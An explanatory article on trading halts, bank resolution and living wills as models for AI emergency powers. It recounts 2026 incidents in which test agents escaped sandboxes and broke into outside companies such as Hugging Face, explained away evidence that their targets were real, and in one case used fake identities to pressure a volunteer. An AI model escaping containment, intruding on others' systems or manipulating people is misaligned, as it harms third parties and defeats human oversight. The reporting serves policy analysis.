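# Trading halts and bank resolution as models for AI emergency powers

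## What do trading halts and bank resolution do, and why consider them for AI?

Trading halts and bank resolution are emergency powers that financial authorities use when a market or a bank is failing too fast for ordinary procedures. A trading halt, or circuit breaker, temporarily stops trading, usually automatically when prices move past a preset limit. In a resolution, a public authority takes over a failing bank and restructures or closes it outside ordinary bankruptcy. Large banks also write plans for their own orderly failure, called living wills, which regulators review. Lawmakers and regulators settle in advance who may act and on what grounds, so that a halt can start within seconds and a bank can change hands over a weekend.

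Emergency powers became an issue for AI in 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. An AI developer can also run out of money and abandon customers whose work depends on its models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes modelling AI rules on the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. It argues that AI oversight has two gaps that bank oversight once had: finding a risk does not mean that anyone acts on it, and checking models one at a time misses risks that build up across several companies.

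### Panics that feed on themselves

A fall in price can cause a further fall. Many investors buy securities with borrowed money and pledge them to the lender as collateral. If the price drops, the collateral no longer covers the loan and the lender asks for more. An investor without spare cash has to sell, which pushes the price lower, and another investor who had enough collateral an hour earlier gets the same demand. This can happen even if nobody has changed their mind about what the securities are worth in the long run.

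A bank run starts when depositors expect each other to withdraw their money. They can ask for it back today, but the bank has lent it out in mortgages and business loans that are repaid over years. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 paper is still the standard account of why banks fund themselves this way even though it leaves them open to runs.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who have each put in $1,000, and it has lent out the whole $100,000. If it waits for the loans to be repaid, it can pay everyone back with interest. If it has to sell the loans today, it will get only $70,000. As long as most depositors leave their money in, it makes sense for each of them to do the same. But if more than 70 want their money today, the last to ask will get nothing, so even a depositor who believes the loans are good should withdraw if she expects the others to. A rumour can therefore be enough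 to start a run. Deposit insurance reduces the incentive to run by paying depositors even if the bank can't, but it covers deposits only up to a limit and doesn't protect financial firms that lend to the bank overnight.

### Why bankruptcy was too slow for Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers was an American investment bank that relied heavily on short-term loans from other financial firms. In September 2008 those lenders pulled out, much as depositors do in a bank run. According to a later study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2011), which insures US bank deposits and resolves failed banks, many of Lehman's trading partners pulled their funding, asked for more collateral and began to take their business elsewhere after it reported new losses on September 10. Talks with two possible buyers failed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York would not lend without a sale, and the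 parent company filed for bankruptcy at 1:30 a.m. on Monday, September 15.

Bankruptcy suits a company whose assets will still be there next year. The law freezes most creditors' claims while the company keeps operating and the parties negotiate a plan for its debts. An airline, for example, can keep flying. A bank usually can't keep operating in bankruptcy, because so much of its value depends on other firms' willingness to lend to it and trade with it, and they can stop doing so within hours. US law also exempts derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) from the freeze. Lehman Brothers was party to more than 900,000 derivatives, and for many of them the bankruptcy filing itself counted as a default that let the other side terminate the contract.

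Lehman had also done little to prepare for bankruptcy. According to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, the group had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries, yet it decided in August against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, partly because it believed that planning for bankruptcy would cause it. It hired them on September 10 and started on the petition the next day. As late as September 14, it was considering taking six months to unwind its positions. The bankruptcy examiner reported that the abrupt filing may have destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. That figure is open to dispute, because Fleming and Sarkar also report the view that Lehman lost little on its derivatives after the court overturned claims that trading partners had overstated. They are firmer about the delay, reporting that large institutions needed several years just to terminate their derivatives contracts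 with Lehman, and even longer to settle them.

The damage spread beyond Lehman's creditors. The Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund (a fund that holds short-term debt and investors treat almost like a bank account), owned $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1 percent of its assets. Within two days, its investors asked for about $40 billion back. The fund ran out of cash and had to sell securities. The FDIC notes that these sales pushed prices down further, so the run and the fall in prices were each making the other worse. By the end of the week, investors had pulled roughly $310 billion out of US money market funds, 15 percent of the total, and the Treasury eventually offered a guarantee.

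The FDIC argues that a public takeover that resolved Lehman quickly and kept its systems and staff working could have left ordinary creditors with substantially more and avoided the panic selling. Its estimate is best read as optimistic, because the agency was writing about powers that Congress had just given it and nobody can test what would have happened. Fleming and Sarkar, of the New York Fed, make the more modest claim that a more orderly process could have avoided some of the losses.

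### Buying time, transferring control, preparing for failure

A trading halt gives traders time to find cash, check whether a rumour is true and reconsider their orders. It doesn't change who owns what or who owes what, and it ends by itself. If the bad news turns out to be true, prices will keep falling when trading resumes.

In a bank resolution, the FDIC takes over the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers, and the senior managers lose their jobs. The agency can sell the bank or move its assets and debts to a new owner without the consent of a court or the other parties to the bank's contracts. A temporary "bridge" bank can keep essential functions running while the agency looks for a buyer.

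A living will prepares for a bank's failure without moving money or stopping trades. It is useful because the authority already knows, when the bank fails, which subsidiary holds which contracts and which services other people cannot do without. Even for an ordinary bank, the FDIC normally starts final planning 90 to 100 days before the closure.

None of the three can replace another. A halt in Lehman's shares would not have brought its lenders back, and an authority that seized Lehman without a map of its 209 subsidiaries would not have understood what it controlled.

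### How a frontier model is run and sold

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running a model, called inference, means passing text or other data through the weights to produce an answer. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take thousands of steps towards a task without a person approving each one.

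Who can stop a model depends mostly on where its weights are. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send their requests over the internet. The developer can put filters around the model, cut off a single customer or switch the model off for everyone.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and users run it on their own machines. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, Hugging Face used a Chinese model that it hosted itself. No developer could have switched that copy off from outside. US congressman Ted Lieu gave the same difficulty as a reason for leaving open models out of his shutdown bill. He said in an interview on the site of the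 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) that once the weights are on the internet, people can change whatever they want and the company that made the model can no longer fix it.

Developers also use models internally, for research, testing and writing their own software. Mehta points out that internal use often comes before public release and involves the most capable versions, yet most product regulation takes effect only at release. The incidents of 2026 happened during internal use, which most of this regulation didn't cover.

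### The incidents of 2026

The best-known case began when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked the sandboxes to the outside, a store of software packages. They used the flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and took test solutions from its production database.

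OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first got onto the internet on May 26, during training, and that one internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July the agents crashed the package store by overloading it. The people who handled the outage didn't understand what the agents had been doing, so they repaired the store and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents were online again, and by July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. An alert on July 19 set off the investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day. It later locked away the weights of the model most responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs. The incident closely matches Mehta's first gap, since someone at OpenAI had seen part of the problem almost two months before anyone acted on it.

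OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that turned up three break-ins at outside organisations. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day the review began. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the break-ins.

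Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth case, from January, and judged instead that the models had been misaligned, meaning they had acted against their developer's intentions. In its view, they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

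The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident, during tests in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and one invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The behaviour started on July 25. An alarm went off on July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour.

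Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a configuration error. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Irregular, an outside testing firm whose environments were also involved in the Anthropic cases, ran the Google test and said the same issue had affected other developers. A weakness at one contractor therefore led to break-ins by several companies' models, which is the kind of shared exposure behind Mehta's second gap.

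In these cases, noticing the problem took far longer than stopping it. AISI took three days to notice its incident and an hour to stop it. OpenAI's agents had been back online for eleven days before the decisive alert, and Anthropic found its January incident in August. A power to halt a model within seconds would have changed little before anyone knew about the problem. The published accounts also mention no order from an outside authority. Either the people running the tests ended them or the model stopped on its own. Lieu and a Republican colleague proposed an AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and in August a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

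### A dangerous model or a bankrupt company

All of these were safety failures, in which a solvent company had a dangerous model. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or product availability, and it had the staff and money to deal with the problem once it knew. In such a case, the public needs the model to stop.

An AI developer can also run out of money while its models work as they should and many people depend on them. Inference costs money every hour, so if the developer cannot pay for the computers, hosted access ends for every customer at once. If suddenly losing access would seriously harm people, the model has become a critical service, and the public needs it to keep running at least until its users can move elsewhere.

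The financial tools divide along the same line. A trading halt fits a safety failure better, because it pauses an activity while people find out what is happening. Bank resolution deals with insolvency, and much of it is designed to keep useful functions running under new control. Mehta tends not to separate the two. He proposes stricter rules for any laboratory whose "failure or compromise" would have systemic effects, and he pairs bank living wills with plans for interrupting or retiring dangerous models. But a bank writes its living will to prepare for its own collapse. A plan for withdrawing a dangerous model doesn't settle who would pay for the servers if the developer went bankrupt, or who would then own the weights.

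Both failures can hit the same company. A long pause on its main model cuts off its income, and a company short of cash may lose the security staff who guard its weights. An authority could then be dealing with a model that should stay off while creditors want to sell its weights to the highest bidder.

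## How does a trading halt work?

The trading halt is the simplest of the financial emergency tools, and the American version was a response to the stock market crash of October 1987. Between the close on Tuesday, October 13 and the close on Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31 percent. It fell 22.6 percent on that Monday alone, far more than on either day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan set up a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady and gave it 60 days to find out what had happened.

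The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) found that US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value during the crash, though only 3 percent of publicly traded US shares changed hands. Much of the selling came from a small number of institutions, some of which used portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to limit a client's losses by selling as prices fall. Portfolio insurers often sell stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole index, because these are quicker to trade than hundreds of separate stocks. They sell according to a formula, whether or not the price is reasonable. On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other traders expected more of these sales and sold ahead of them.

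Parts of the market then stopped working. After midday on October 19, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system was no longer useful to arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets. They would normally have bought futures when these became cheap relative to stocks. Without those buyers, futures fell further below stock prices, which pushed stocks down again. Communication lines jammed, and some exchanges decided on their own to halt trading in individual stocks or options.

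Brady's task force concluded that trading will stop anyway in a violent enough market, so it is better to plan the stop than to leave it to "chaos and system failure". A planned halt would give firms time to settle their debts and check that everyone was solvent, and would let exchanges publicise how many more sellers than buyers there were, which might attract bargain hunters. Portfolio insurers had assumed that they could always sell huge amounts quickly, and the task force expected a standing rule that trading might stop to make that assumption harder to hold even before a crisis.

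The task force acknowledged that halts can trap investors who want to sell and can disrupt hedging (making trades to offset the risk of other trades). It insisted that stocks, futures and options must halt together, because closing one market shifts pressure to the others. It wanted one agency to coordinate this and thought the Federal Reserve was well qualified. The US instead kept separate regulators for stocks and futures, and the exchanges coordinate their halts through matching rules.

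### Halting the whole market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the first rules on October 19, 1988, a year to the day after the crash. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts how rising stock prices made these thresholds smaller in percentage terms. They were equivalent to falls of 12 and 19 percent in 1988, but only 4.5 and 7 percent by July 1996. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but on October 27 that year the market hit both in one afternoon. The total fall was about 7 percent, which the industry thought too small to justify a halt.

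The SEC then approved thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. These were too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the market dropped 9 percent and rebounded. The present thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent date from 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022. Exchanges now measure the fall in the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, from its close on the previous trading day.

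Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 7,700. Today's thresholds are then:

| Fall from previous close | S&P 500 level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 7,161 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13 percent | 6,699 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20 percent | 6,160 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

If the index reaches 7,161 at 10 a.m., trading stops until at least 10:15. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), each of the first two thresholds can trigger only one halt a day. If the index recovers to 7,400 and then drops back through 7,161, trading continues unless it reaches 6,699. All three thresholds are measured from yesterday's close, so another 7 percent fall after the reopening doesn't by itself cause a second halt. On March 16, 2020, one of four days that month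 when the 7 percent halt took effect, the index eventually fell 12.18 percent, just short of the second threshold.

Late in the afternoon, only a fall of 20 percent stops trading. This exception makes sense because the regular session ends at 4 p.m. A 15-minute halt that began at 3:40 would leave almost no time to reopen, and the New York Stock Exchange holds no reopening auctions after 3:50.

During a halt, traders can still cancel orders and submit new ones for the reopening auction. The auction collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price, so the first trade doesn't depend on which order arrived first. Options exchanges stop trading when the stock exchanges do and cancel any trade made after the halt begins.

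### Limits on a single stock

A market-wide halt can miss severe trouble in individual stocks. In the flash crash of 2010, many stocks plunged suddenly and then returned to roughly their earlier prices. The exchanges first tried a simple pause in trading for single stocks. In April 2013 they began to replace it with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades at extreme prices and pauses trading in the stock only if the price pressure lasts.

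Under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' agreement on these limits, each stock has a reference price, which is its average trade price over the previous five minutes. Trades may take place only within a band around that price. The band is normally 5 percent either way for stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, both indexes of large companies, and 10 percent for most smaller companies. Stocks priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is often hectic.

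If a large company's stock has a reference price of $25, it can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price falls so quickly that the lowest price any seller is asking is $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange where the company has its main listing declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes. A sharp rise works the same way in reverse.

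The 15 seconds help separate a typing error, or a moment with no buyers, from a real change in what people will pay. A mistaken order at $15 can't execute, so it does no damage and trading doesn't need to stop. If bad news means the company is worth $20, sellers will still be waiting at $23.75 when the 15 seconds run out. The pause then gives buyers and sellers time to find the new price.

Because the reference price moves with the market, these limits catch fast falls but miss large, gradual ones. A stock that slides by 4 percent every ten minutes could lose much of its value in a day without a pause. The market-wide rule has the opposite weakness, since it measures the fall from the previous day's close and doesn't distinguish a slow decline from a sudden one.

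The exchanges have had to correct the single-stock system several times. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), a flaw in how they set the day's first reference price caused pauses at the wrong price levels, and pauses became much rarer once they fixed it. The bands also used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading. When the bands narrowed at 9:45 a.m., some traders had not yet updated their prices, and more than 21 percent of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. The SEC let the exchanges drop the wider morning bands.

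After reopenings caused trouble during volatile trading on August 24, 2015, the exchanges redesigned the process to keep stocks from reopening at a poor price and immediately pausing again. Since November 2017, no exchange may resume trading in a paused stock until the stock's main exchange has held a reopening auction. If the auction can't find a price within the permitted range, the main exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range.

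Trading hours are getting longer, and price limits may be extended to cover the new hours. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the exchanges' proposal for limits between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The price bands would be at least 20 percent wide on each side and would stay fixed all night. A stock halted overnight would not reopen before 4 a.m. The exchanges describe this as a first phase and plan to collect data before they propose permanent limits.

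### Suspension by order of the SEC

The SEC can also stop trading in a stock on its own. The law firm Perkins Coie traces this power to section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the agency suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days if it believes the public interest requires it. No particular fall in price is necessary. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives examples of grounds for suspension, including a company that has stopped filing financial reports, doubts about whether its press releases are true, and signs of market manipulation.

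An automatic halt gives people time to absorb information that is already public. An SEC suspension is often a response to missing or false information, which would take longer than 15 minutes to correct. The agency gives no warning, partly to protect its investigation and partly to avoid harming a company it may decide not to suspend. Shareholders also have no price threshold to watch, so they can suddenly find that they can't sell.

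When the ten days end, a stock listed on an exchange resumes trading immediately. If the stock trades over the counter, through dealers, normal quotation resumes only after a dealer reviews the company's information and files a form with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's own regulator. If no dealer is willing to do that, the shares may be worthless. The SEC acknowledges that a suspension often causes a dramatic drop in a stock's price, and says it uses the power only when it thinks investors may be relying on poor or false information.

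### Stopping one firm's computers

Index thresholds and ten-day suspensions do little to help when the problem is a single firm's software. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure on August 1, 2012 to old code in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

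Knight had stopped using the old code in 2003 but never deleted it. A counter had once stopped this code from sending orders when a customer had all the shares they wanted. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't check whether the old code still worked. In July 2012, Knight set out to install new software on the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had formerly switched on the old code. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

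When the market opened on August 1, orders that reached the eighth server triggered the old code, which kept sending new orders with no counter to stop it. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares short, so it owed shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

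Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system remained connected to the market. Its monitoring tool depended on a person watching the screen, who had to remember each account's limit because the tool didn't show it. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

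The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required a broker connected to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits. The broker must review those controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that filled up with unwanted shares, but it had not connected the account to any control that could stop an order. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule, more than a year after the loss.

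European rules are more explicit about a kill switch. The EU's regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, in its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires each firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use several switches and procedures rather than one physical button, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

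*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, an EU regulation that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces, requires trading venues to have their own kill switch. A venue must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks for help because its own systems have failed, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. The venue needs this ability because a firm whose computers are out of control may not be able to use its own kill switch. Neither switch reverses completed trades. If Knight had cancelled every open order after 20 minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had bought by then.

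### Guardrails for AI traders

The Bank of England is studying whether AI trading agents need something similar. In April, it told a parliamentary committee that it was working with other countries' authorities on tests of how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The tests focus on herding, where many traders make the same move at once. Portfolio insurers did this in 1987 because their formulas triggered sales at the same time.

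Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that agents might respond alike to the same event and make a market fall worse. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm, to see which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden didn't propose a rule, but said this work could also explore "whether guardrails are needed", comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

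Such a guardrail would be hard to apply only to AI agents, because exchanges would need to know which orders came from them. EU firms must already be able to trace an order to an algorithm, but many trading algorithms are fixed formulas that don't use an AI model. Stopping everyone would avoid that problem but would also shut out the human buyers who might have steadied the market.

### The design features of a halt

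Automatic trading halts have a public trigger, a narrow scope, a fixed duration, a central point of control and a set procedure for restarting. SEC suspensions and firms' kill switches have only some of these features.

Because the trigger is public, anyone watching the S&P 500 can work out when trading will stop. No official has to decide during a crash whether investors are panicking, and nobody can accuse an official of acting too early to protect a favoured firm. But traders can also see the halt coming and may sell faster to get out first, which is known as the magnet effect. China abandoned its market-wide halt in January 2016 after it triggered on two of its first four days, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

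A trading halt is narrow even when it closes the whole market, because it stops only trading and listed companies carry on with their business. A pause in a single stock is narrower still. A narrow stop depends on good records, which is why the European rules make firms trace every order to its source. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where their unwanted shares were coming from, because the account also held positions from other parts of the business.

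A fixed duration keeps a halt from dragging on because nobody wants responsibility for ending it. The first halt under the 1988 rules would have lasted an hour, and its modern equivalent lasts 15 minutes. The SEC can also suspend trading in a single stock at its discretion, but only for up to ten business days. By contrast, a firm that uses its own kill switch generally decides when to resume trading.

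Central control matters because the same company's shares trade on many exchanges, and a halt on only one would move the selling to the others. Before each of the four halts in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators. When the index crossed the threshold, halt messages went out and trading stopped in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. But across the four days, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halt messages and had to be cancelled, and some futures kept trading for a minute. Nasdaq's options exchanges have since removed the delays in their systems. Under the permanent rules, the exchanges take part in industry-wide tests, and trading firms in those tests must report any failure to process the halt messages.

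The exchanges also set the rules for restarting trading in advance. On the New York Stock Exchange, a firm assigned to each stock runs the reopening auction and can set the price by hand if the orders are badly unbalanced. The two electronic exchanges in the same group set a permitted price range and, if no price within it works, widen it and try again five minutes later. A stock that hasn't reopened by 3:50 p.m. waits for the closing auction. After a 20 percent fall, trading resumes at the usual time on the next trading day.

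Trading can resume without anyone showing that the cause of the fall has gone away. In March 2020, every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, although the pandemic behind the selling was only beginning. After any market-wide halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis and recommendations. They must also review the system whenever the market falls by 5 percent, even if trading never stops.

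## Do trading halts reduce panic?

The smooth reopenings of March 2020 don't show that the halts calmed investors, because prices might have settled without them. Since the 1987 crash, economists have argued over whether halts reduce panic. They have had few cases to study, because the US market-wide rule stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020.

### Arguments for and against halts

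The usual argument for a halt is about investors who bought shares with borrowed money and must quickly find more collateral when prices drop. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government, the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explains that brokers who suspect a default may protect themselves with orders that sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Those orders add to the selling. A pause gives investors time to find the collateral and brokers less reason to sell.

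A trading halt can also bring in buyers. An investor who thinks a share is cheap at $44 may still wait if prices are moving too fast for her to know what she will pay. Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that this uncertainty drives away bargain hunters when they are most needed, and that a halt can bring them back. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review by the economist Lucy Ackert for the Government Office for Science, points out that Greenwald and Stein modelled a single stock, so their result is only suggestive for a whole market.

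The flash crash of 2010 fits this argument well. At about 2:45 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The Dow stopped falling at around the same time and rebounded within minutes. Ackert attributes the crash to a temporary shortage of buyers, a problem that a pause might solve.

A halt also prevents people from selling when they need to, as when a fund must raise cash that day to repay its investors, and it leaves everyone else without a current price. Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that large price swings do no harm if people have good reasons to change their minds about what shares are worth. Blocking trades then only delays the move to the new price. Goldstein and Kavajecz, whose study of the 1997 halts appears in both reviews, found that traders rushed to trade before the halt and were slow to put their orders back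 the next day. They concluded that closing the market created more uncertainty than leaving it open while prices fell.

Whether a halt helps depends largely on why prices are falling. If lenders are forcing investors to sell shares that others would buy an hour later, a pause can help. If a pandemic has made companies less valuable, their shares will fall whenever trading resumes. An index threshold can't distinguish between these cases, and a real crash often involves both.

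### The magnet effect

The possibility of a halt can also change how people trade beforehand. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how this could produce the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to sell a million shares by the end of the day. It would normally spread the sales over several hours to give buyers time to arrive. If the index is down 6 percent and trading stops at 7 percent, the fund may not get those hours, so it sells more shares now, to fewer buyers, at a lower price. That pushes the index closer to 7 percent and gives the next fund the same reason to hurry. Any threshold announced in advance can give people a reason to act before it takes effect, and this could include AI developers facing a preset limit.

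Subrahmanyam also considered a main market and a smaller one that halt together. As traders move to the smaller market, price swings shrink in the main market and grow in the smaller one. A regulator who looked only at the main market could therefore conclude that the rule was working.

The funds in this account have to sell for reasons that the theory takes as given. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, instead derived the selling from investors' own choices, and found a magnet effect even in a market without panic or secret information. Their model covers one trading day, with one stock and two groups of investors who can lend to each other. The stock pays a single dividend at the end of the day. Until then, the expected dividend depends on a quantity D, which changes with the news:

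dD = μD dt + σD dZ

Here μ is the average growth rate, σ sets the size of the random shocks and dZ is the shock. Group A knows the true growth rate. Group B believes it is μ + δ, where δ rises after good news and falls after bad news, so B is usually the more pessimistic group when the market is falling. Each group maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth at the end of the day, so it will not accept any risk of losing everything. If the stock falls from its opening price S₀ to (1 − α)S₀, where α is 0.07 for a 7 percent threshold, the market closes for the rest of the day.

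Without the halt rule, the stock price is an average of what optimists and pessimists think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, which is safe because they can sell some if the price starts to fall.

Investors can't trade once the market closes. A very bad dividend could then leave an optimist with debts he can't pay, so he must sell shares to repay all his borrowing before trading stops. The pessimists no longer have anyone to lend to and must put that money into shares, but they will buy only at a price that looks right to them. The price at closure therefore reflects only the pessimists' view, however little of the market's wealth they own.

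Suppose the optimists value the stock at $100 and the pessimists at $90. If the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth, the price is normally about $99 and falls to $90 when the market closes. If the groups are equally rich, the price falls only from about $95 to $90. The model therefore predicts that a halt rule adds more volatility when pessimists own a small share of the wealth.

Because investors anticipate this, the optimists start to reduce their borrowing before the price reaches the threshold, which makes the price lower than it would have been without the rule. Near the threshold, bad news lowers the price both by reducing the expected dividend and by making a closure at the pessimists' price more likely. This raises volatility, especially when much of the day remains. When the price is far from the threshold, the rule barely changes the chance of reaching it. This effect generally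 grows as the price falls, then disappears just before the threshold, when the price would almost certainly reach it with or without the rule.

The rule does prevent some very large falls within a day, because trading stops. Volatility may therefore look lower to a regulator who measures it by the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, even though it rises when measured by how sharply prices move from minute to minute. Chen and colleagues also warn that estimates based on price records from before a rule existed will understate how often halts will occur.

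In the model, the market closes for the rest of the day, as US markets would after a 20 percent fall. A 15-minute halt leaves borrowers exposed for much less time, so the effect should be weaker.

### Tests of the magnet effect

The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds a test on S&P 500 futures. According to Vereckey, the test uses data from 2013 to 2020 to compare trading when the market was close to a halt threshold with trading when it was further away. Closer to the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market got. This matches the prediction, but a market near a threshold has already fallen by several percent, which is enough to make traders nervous. The present halt rule applied throughout the period, so the data can't show how traders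 would have behaved without it.

Laboratory experiments can supply the missing comparison between markets with and without halts. In *An experimental study of circuit breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran nine small markets under rules that imposed a closure for the rest of the trading period, a temporary halt, or no interruption. Participants traded earlier when they faced a closure. The halt rules did not affect how far prices strayed from the asset's true value. Nine laboratory markets can't reproduce a crash in which real investors owe their brokers money, but the result supports the idea that people hurry more to trade before a long closure than before a short halt.

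Many exchanges also limit how far the price of a single stock or futures contract can move in a day, and these limits take effect far more often than market-wide halts. Ackert's review cites studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Egypt, and others that found none in Spanish shares or Japanese index futures. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite effect in China. People can usually keep trading within a price limit, which may explain why they don't always rush to get out.

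### China, January 2016

China introduced its market-wide halt at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5 percent, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7 percent, the market would close until the next day.

On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell through both thresholds, and the market closed for the day seven minutes after reopening from the first halt. On January 7 the index fell through both again, and the second fall took one minute, according to the German broadcaster DW. The trading session lasted half an hour. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that share prices had by then fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December.

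China's securities regulator suspended the rule that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman denied the rule was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together.

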